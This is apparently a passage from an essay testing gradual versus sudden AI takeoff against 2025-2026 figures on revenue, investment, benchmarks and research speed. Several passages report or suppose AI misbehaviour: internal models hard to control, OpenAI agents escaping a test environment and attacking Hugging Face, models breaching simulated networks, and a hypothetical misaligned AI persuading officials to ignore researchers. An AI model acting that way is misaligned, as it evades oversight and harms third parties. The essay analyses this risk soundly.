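Christiano's mechanism needs money to flow into AI as soon as weak systems earn something, or as soon as investors can see that better ones would. Over the past two years, investment has been driven mostly by what investors expect better systems to earn, rather than by what current systems earn.

In 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, which means it spent about $2.70 for every dollar it earned. By the third quarter of 2026 this had fallen to $1.03. OpenAI still spends about $2.10 for every dollar it earns, after some adjustments to its costs, down from about $2.50 in the second quarter. Christiano said in 2021 that no deep-learning lab was close to covering its costs, but he expected this to change, and Anthropic now nearly covers its own.

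Commitments to future spending are much larger, but Anthropic's $900.9 billion is spread over many years. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, which is less than the company's current annualized sales. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
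|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

To cover the middle period from sales alone, Anthropic would need revenue about 45 percent above its present run rate, before paying for staff or anything else. Another quarter of growth like the last would achieve that. The true burden is probably heavier, because an earlier version of the total excluded a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026)), and some contracts require payment even for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use.

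OpenAI's plans rely much more on future growth. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, puts the company's computing commitments at about $750 billion to the end of the decade. Even spread over four years, they come to nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualized revenue, which did not grow in October or November.

Investors are paying for these expectations in advance. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). That valuation is more than 18 times Anthropic's run rate. Some of the money comes from companies that sell the company computing. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and others agreed to put $26 billion into the share sale (Milwaukee Sun, *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*).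 A chipmaker that invests in a customer is betting partly on its own future orders, so its investment is not independent evidence that AI will earn the money back.

The correction to OpenAI's run rate showed how much share prices depend on these expectations, since the company's customers were using as much AI as before. When the reported figure fell by about $20 billion, the Nasdaq share index dropped 1.25 percent, and Oracle, CoreWeave and Nvidia, which supply computing or chips, fell further (Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*).

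This fits Christiano's mechanism, which has always allowed for investors acting on expected profits. Early investment may smooth progress more, since it pays for the search for improvements before revenue from weak products could have. But investors' expectations can change faster than sales, and Christiano conceded in 2021 that a sudden enough rise in spending would make his view more like Yudkowsky's. So far, spending has risen less suddenly than the announced totals would imply. Anthropic signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars in about a year, but the payments are spread over nearly two decades.

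Some of the investment is also a bet on acceleration. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Like the investors in Christiano's example, Anthropic's investors are paying for a slightly better product that will earn slightly more, but they are also paying for the feedback loop that could end gradual progress.

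Christiano had expected buyers to bid up the prices of scarce inputs, and Anthropic's accounts show signs of this. Computing power bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than power under its multi-year contracts, according to the filing Nolan quotes. The company named this as the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. A lab that wants to scale up quickly therefore has to pay extra, one of the frictions that gradualists expect to slow a takeoff. The extra expense would matter less to a lab that could make rapid progress on the chips it already has.

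### The effect on output

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US output by about 0.3 percent. Much of the spending goes on imports, which add to output in other countries. The gain is about 0.6 percent when the effect of the accompanying stock market boom is included. Furman expects the construction boom to be among the largest in US peacetime history.

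Christiano and Yudkowsky's unfinished bet was about world output growing 10 percent in a single year. Furman's estimate is far below that. It also mostly measures the effects of building for AI and of shareholders becoming richer, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about what AI itself would produce. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky should be surprised that growth from AI has not shown up in world output. AI sales of $131 billion are about 0.11 percent of that output, and even if AI were worth five times what customers paid for it, the gain would be under 1 percent. Christiano expected the growth to show up only after AI revenue had reached the trillions, and Yudkowsky expected it not to show up at all.

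### Capability as the money rose

If investment removes the opportunities for sudden leaps, general ability should have risen without them as spending grew. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, a record score of 174, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That five-point gain was above the trend, but it equals a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate. About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

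Scores on some individual tests rose far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In its announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for the new model and about 21 percent for the next best models.

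The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In December 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it. The conditions made the attacks easier, since there were no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

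One explanation is that these tasks take many steps, and a single failure can ruin the whole attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking into a network takes 30 steps and the model has to get every one right.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

If a model's success rate on each step of a multi-step task rises steadily from 80 to 99 percent, it goes from almost never completing the task to usually completing it. Scoring only the final result makes this steady improvement look like a jump.

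The choice of tests adds to the effect. Researchers design new benchmarks to be hard for current models, so scores start near zero. If the tasks are about equally difficult, models learn to do most of them at around the same time. Scores also depend on how a test is run. Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

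The combined index has the opposite weakness, which is that it can hide sudden gains. Scores on tests of different difficulty rise at different times, so combining them produces a smoother line than most of the tests would show separately. A sudden gain in one decisive skill, such as running AI research without help, might move the index by only a few points.

A jump in a test score can also mean a jump in AI's effect on the world, much as steady progress in aeroplanes led to sudden progress in ocean crossings. A company that hires a freelancer wants the whole project, so an agent that reliably completes the first 90 percent may save it little. The Remote Labor Index measures finished work, which makes its rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year more worrying for gradualists than the ARC-AGI-3 result. They can take some comfort from the weaker agents that came in between, which completed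 about 21 percent of the projects.

It is hard to show that AI progress became smoother as revenue and investment rose. Anthropic's run rate grew about eightyfold between the end of 2024 and October 2026, while the index rose at a fairly steady rate and then slightly faster. Christiano's mechanism predicts this, but the two AI trends in the AI Impacts study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no large jumps either, and far less money went into them. AI progress may be smooth at any level of funding, in which case the recent record is weak evidence that investment makes it smooth.

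The evidence is clearer that sales follow capability only loosely in the short run. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for the best score on Epoch's index and broke into the hardest network that the UK institute had built, yet OpenAI's revenue stayed flat. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, linked the stagnation to the model's poor reception. Customers could also choose a comparable model from Anthropic, and large companies had only a few weeks to change their software. Still, OpenAI's sales alone that autumn would have wrongly suggested that its models had stopped improving.

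## Economic observations that could still separate the two views

Gradualists and discontinuists can both accept the record up to late 2026. They disagree about the next few years, and at least six of their disagreements concern things that could show up in product releases, company accounts or economic statistics. Discontinuists also disagree with one another about what will cause the jump. Byrnes expects it to come from a new method, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to come from the kind of system that companies already build. In forecasts such as *AI 2027*, it comes from AI that does AI research. A single result can therefore count against one version of the discontinuist view but not the others.

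### Who makes the next large advance

Christiano expects the next large advance to come from a firm in the funded mainstream of the field, because those firms have the chips, the researchers and a commercial reason to look. Byrnes expects it to come from a few people with a method that nobody funds yet. Yudkowsky gave a more specific version in 2021, in which somebody spends $1 billion on the path that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it.

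So far the large firms are ahead. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that in September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap". The autumn's mathematical proofs, which came from unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, are better evidence than an executive's praise of his own product.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the lab closest to Byrnes's picture. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. He thinks current models generalise far worse than people. According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), he favours a learning mechanism more like the brain's and plans no products before superintelligence. SSI published no research in its first two years, and investors valued it at $32 billion when it had no revenue or product, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了*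 (2026).

SSI has raised a total of $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Some of that money came from Nvidia. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia had taken a stake and that SSI expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. 余 puts the investment at $5 billion and writes that Nvidia got rare access to SSI's secret research. In August, an investor at one of SSI's backers said he had tried the year's most important model, but did not name it. Unverified rumours credited a lab outside the leading group with a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, which Byrnes thinks language models lack.

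If SSI made the next jump, both sides could cite it as evidence. Its $7 billion in funding is more than 200 times the cost of the remaining research, even on Byrnes's upper estimate, so it is hardly a small, neglected project. Investors paid for expected value long before there was revenue, as Christiano's mechanism allows. But SSI sells no weaker versions, so customers would get no warning from them. On Yudkowsky's criterion, which view the jump supported would depend on whether any other lab had spent $100 million on the same method, and outsiders don't know what the method is.

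Other well-funded newcomers also make the distinction less clear. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* relays a *Financial Times* report that Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a company with 43 staff that aims to speed up science. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes an OpenAI round about nine times as large.

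A large advance from a lab with little revenue would be stronger evidence than one from a large firm. Suppose gradualists give a 5 percent chance that the next large advance comes from a lab with little revenue, and discontinuists give 20 percent. Such an advance would favour the discontinuist view by 4 to 1. An advance at a large firm would favour the gradualist view by only about 1.2 to 1, because many discontinuists expect that too. One participant in the takeoff debate thought that if AGI came before 2035, there was about a 65 percent chance that language models would have led to it more or less directly.

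### Models that labs keep to themselves

Revenue comes from the models that customers can use. Gradualists expect these models to trail the best internal ones by months, because a lab that withholds a better product loses sales to a rival that doesn't. People who expect a jump inside a lab expect the gap to widen, because the lab may gain more from using a system that can do AI research than from selling it.

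The gap between internal and released models was apparently large in November 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or even impossible to control. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

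Anonymous employees can't tell us how many months long the gap is. But the Riemann proof is public evidence that the gap exists, because Anthropic's mathematician worked with an unreleased research version of Claude.

Fear is only one reason for the gap. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, then released it to the public on 9 July. Labs also restrict particular abilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a safeguard that sends some requests for help with developing frontier language models to an Opus model instead. Customers therefore can't buy all of the ability that matters most for a software feedback loop.

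High cost can also keep an ability out of the market. If an AI costs $10,000 per hour of work and the price of that level of ability falls by 90 percent a year, the price will take two years to reach $100, which is closer to what a skilled professional charges. During those two years, a lab could use the ability on its most valuable problems while the rest of the economy went without it.

Withholding better models breaks the link between revenue and capability in two ways. Revenue can grow while the product stays the same, and outsiders can't see how capable the best internal model is. Suppose a lab's best internal model is three months ahead of the one it sells, on an index that rises by 14 points a year. The gap is 3.5 points. If the lab stops releasing better models and its research continues at the same pace, the gap a year later is 17.5 points. Sales might still double that year as more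 companies adopt the old model.

Revenue could also stall, say at $200 billion a year, because labs withheld models they considered too powerful. This would look like the plateau that some discontinuists expect from weak AI, but it would not be evidence about the limits of language models. A fast takeoff would still become more likely, because very powerful AI would exist before it had much effect on the economy.

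Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies keep their models in-house and offer outside access only through products for business, science and mathematics. Revenue would then reflect the abilities of the internal models again, at least in those fields. Without such a compromise, the most useful number a lab could publish is how long it uses each model before selling it. If that delay rose from a few months to more than a year, outsiders could no longer judge AI's abilities by its sales.

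### Computing power and the speed of research

A lab can use its chips to serve customers or to do research. If gradualists are right, customers should keep a large share, and research should speed up by tens of percent at a time as AI takes over tasks one by one. If takeoff starts inside a lab, its managers will eventually find that an hour of computing is worth more to an AI researcher than to a customer. They will move chips from customers to research, and research will become several times faster within months.

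OpenAI has not published how it divides its chips, but *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the AI agents its researchers use. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If 1,000 researchers averaged $2,000 a day for 250 days a year (invented figures), that would come to $500 million, or 1 percent of OpenAI's run rate. Researchers' agents would then use little computing compared with paying customers, although this estimate excludes training and experiments.

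AI labs can reassign chips quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used to train Astra-class models by trial and error fell by 59 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These numbers imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. All of these chips were used for research, but a lab that can redirect chips within a week could presumably take them from customers almost as fast, as far as its contracts allow.

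Measures of research speed differ greatly depending on what they count. These are from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| How much faster the best model can make a small training program run | 3 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |
| How often the best model's next research step beats the person's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

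AI improved sharply at the well-specified task, where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up, but by only 13 percentage points at choosing what to do next. Even that second comparison is biased in the models' favor, because Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Yet Anthropic found no leap in its formal assessments of later models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, it concluded that the model is not close to replacing its researchers and doesn't cross the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. It found that Fable 5.1 affected research speed in line with existing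 trends, and outside testing by METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, was consistent with this. These assessments cover models that Anthropic sells, not the research version that worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

Even if researchers produce several times as much, research as a whole may not go several times as fast, because part of the time is spent waiting for experiments. If waiting takes a fraction *w* of the time and AI makes the rest of the work *s* times as fast, research goes 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times as fast.

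| Speed-up of everything except waiting | Waiting is 20% of the time | Waiting is 50% | Waiting is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | 2 times | 1.25 times |

The table is somewhat pessimistic, since researchers would reorganise their work to wait less. But OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

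The same arithmetic applies to work that AI can't do yet. If AI does 26 percent of the work, as it did at Anthropic in August, and people do the other 74 percent at their old speed, all the work together gets done at most 1.35 times as fast. With 90 percent automated the limit is 10 times, and with 99 percent it is 100 times. A steady rise in the automated share therefore produces gains of tens of percent for a long time and then what looks like a leap, provided there are enough chips.

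Both views predict modest gains at present, so today's figures hardly separate them. They will be easier to tell apart once AI does most of the research. If the work by then is mostly waiting for experiments, research speed will level off at perhaps two or three times the old rate; otherwise it will keep multiplying.

The pace of general progress has not quadrupled so far. Quadrupling would mean gaining about 56 points a year on Epoch's index instead of 14. Anthropic writes that the length of task AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four, which is 1.75 times as fast.

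Safety measures make research speed harder to interpret. OpenAI paused trial-and-error training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to be limited more and more by how much confidence there is in monitoring, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. If they do, flat research speed might mean only that labs had decided to go slower.

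### Whether sales level off while capability rises

Gradualists expect AI revenue to pass $1 trillion a year and then $10 trillion before growth becomes explosive. Discontinuists expect it to level off below that, or takeoff to come first. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach $1 trillion in just under two years. If it only doubled, it would reach $1 trillion in about three years and $10 trillion in just over six. On Christiano's original assumptions, reaching $1 trillion without a takeoff would shift the odds towards gradualism by a further factor of 1.9.

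Revenue tells us more in combination with capability:

| | Revenue keeps rising | Revenue levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of models on sale keeps rising | Favours gradualists | Favours discontinuists |
| Capability levels off | Customers are catching up with existing models | Language models have reached a limit, and a new method could still bring a jump |

The bottom left case is easy to mistake for a gradualist success. Anthropic thinks models are unlikely to stop improving, but expects that if they did, companies would still keep changing how they work for some time. Sales could then climb towards $1 trillion without bringing a takeoff any closer.

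Falling prices can look like the top right case. If the price of a given piece of work falls by 40 percent, customers have to buy 67 percent more of it to keep revenue level. If the price falls by 90 percent, they have to buy ten times as much to keep revenue level and 30 times as much to triple it. A plateau in sales is therefore evidence for the discontinuist view only if use has levelled off as well. OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn don't count as such evidence, since they lasted two months and Anthropic's sales were growing.

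Revenue also pays for the next training systems. One LessWrong commenter thought revenues of $1 trillion were plausible by about 2030 to 2032 and would pay for training systems that draw 30 to 50 gigawatts, but expected manufacturers to take longer to build them. If so, revenue could pass $1 trillion well before the systems it funds have any effect on capability.

### Margins and leads

In a gradual takeoff, competitors soon match a better model, so its maker earns a premium for a few months and then has to cut prices. A software feedback loop would widen the leader's advantage even if its lead in time stayed the same. For two labs on the same path, a three-month lead makes the leader's software 1.4 times as efficient if efficiency doubles every six months, and eight times as efficient if the doubling time falls to one month.

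AI companies' leads over one another have been short. R&D World reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 65 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and that Fable 5 cost roughly twice as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. By the end of September, Anthropic and OpenAI were each undercutting their own best model. Last Week in AI (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most work, and that OpenAI offered a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said nearly matched GPT-6 Astra. Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks. Anthropic had an operating loss again in the third quarter.

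This is what gradualists would predict, but it is only weak evidence against a discontinuity. The discontinuist argument requires one lab to be ahead when AI crosses a threshold, and a lead of a few weeks might be enough. Margins also depend on things unrelated to the dispute, such as the price of chips bought at short notice. And the comparisons cover only models on sale, so a lab could be far ahead internally while competing on price with its public products.

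### World growth and the point of no return

Christiano expected world output to grow by 10 percent in a single year before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky did not. Gradualists think many useful systems will add up to a visible change before any one system is decisive, whereas discontinuists think adoption is too slow for that. AI's effect on output so far is well below 1 percent.

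A rebound from a recession could raise growth without AI. A new technology can also lower output temporarily. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt have summarised evidence that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly reorganisation first. Slow growth in the early years of a technology is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

If AGI is near, however, the output test can already help separate the two views. Suppose world output doubles during 2030. The takeoff counts as slow only if output has first doubled over four years, for instance from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029. If output grows by 3 percent in 2026, it has to grow by an average of 25 percent a year over the next three years. Anyone who expects AGI to double output in 2030 should expect either that much growth beforehand or a fast takeoff.

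A defender of the discontinuist side made a similar judgement in a 2024 LessWrong discussion, offering to bet at 2 to 1 that Christiano's central predictions would fail, and that output would not double over four years before doubling within one. They said they were not very confident, but risking $2 to win $1 makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 67 percent. They reasoned that developers were scaling AI up much faster than AI was producing economic value, and that automated research would widen the gap.

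The rapid growth of AI revenue has undercut the first half of this reasoning, but the second half has held up, since automation is further ahead inside the labs than in the wider economy. The offer to bet had no precise terms, and the person who made it expected them to be hard to set, because someone who wins a bet on a sudden takeoff may not be able to collect.

Kokotajlo objected to this whole approach in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that the date that matters to people trying to prevent a catastrophe is the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI's abilities lead to both this point and faster economic growth, each after its own delay. If, to use invented figures, useful abilities took three years to show up in world output and dangerous ones took six months to make somebody too powerful to challenge,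 growth would come first only if the useful abilities arrived more than two and a half years before the dangerous ones, which there is no particular reason to expect.

He gave several examples of how the point of no return might come first. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could be the power behind a political faction. Rival states might hoard their best systems instead of selling them. An AI with bad goals could persuade officials to keep ignoring a small group of worried researchers instead of having to defeat an army, and persuading officials is much quicker than building factories.

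Kokotajlo also pointed to European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warned against relying on such analogies, and Christiano disputed this one.

Christiano still expected growth to come first. He thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, fast enough to use them in the months or years before much better versions appeared. Claude Code's rapid sales support his view for software. Robots, power stations and drug trials take longer, and the economy probably can't grow 10 percent a year without some of them.

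Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return rather than by growth. By his standard, a takeoff is slower if smaller failures serve as warnings, AI systems are diverse, people are alarmed about the risk, progress is spread over many projects, and the world has already become strange. Several of these conditions were present in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face served as a warning, and OpenAI changed its training in response. Several companies have models close to the best. Takeoff has therefore been fairly slow so far by this standard, although world output has hardly changed.

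### Which observations arrive in time

An observation is useful if the two views imply different results for it and if it arrives while people can still respond. World growth would separate the views most clearly but leave the least time to respond. This ranking weighs both criteria.

| Rank | Observation | How well a clear result would separate the views | When it would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
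| 1 | Research speed and the division of chips | Well, once AI does most of the research | Months before a takeoff that starts in a lab |
| 2 | Gap between internal models and those on sale | Moderately | Now, but only roughly |
| 3 | Revenue compared with capability | Moderately | Over the next two to six years |
| 4 | Source of the next large advance | Well if it is a small lab, poorly if it is a large firm | Possibly not before the takeoff |
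| 5 | Leaders' margins and leads | Poorly | Every quarter |
| 6 | World growth of 10 percent | Very well | Probably too late |

Research speed is the first thing to watch because the software feedback loop is the most likely way for large revenue to precede a sudden jump, and research speed changes early in that loop. If a lab's research speed doubled twice within six months, that would be strong evidence for a fast takeoff, even if its sales had not changed. It would be strong evidence against one if AI did nearly all of a lab's research and speed still levelled off at two or three times the old rate. Neither result would be much evidence for or against Byrnes's scenario, where the source of the next advance matters more and that advance may come without warning.

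The top two observations on the list depend most on what labs choose to disclose. Anthropic now has to file accounts, so anyone can follow its revenue, but no comparable filing covers research speed, internal models or chip use. OpenAI has proposed that companies be legally required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly.
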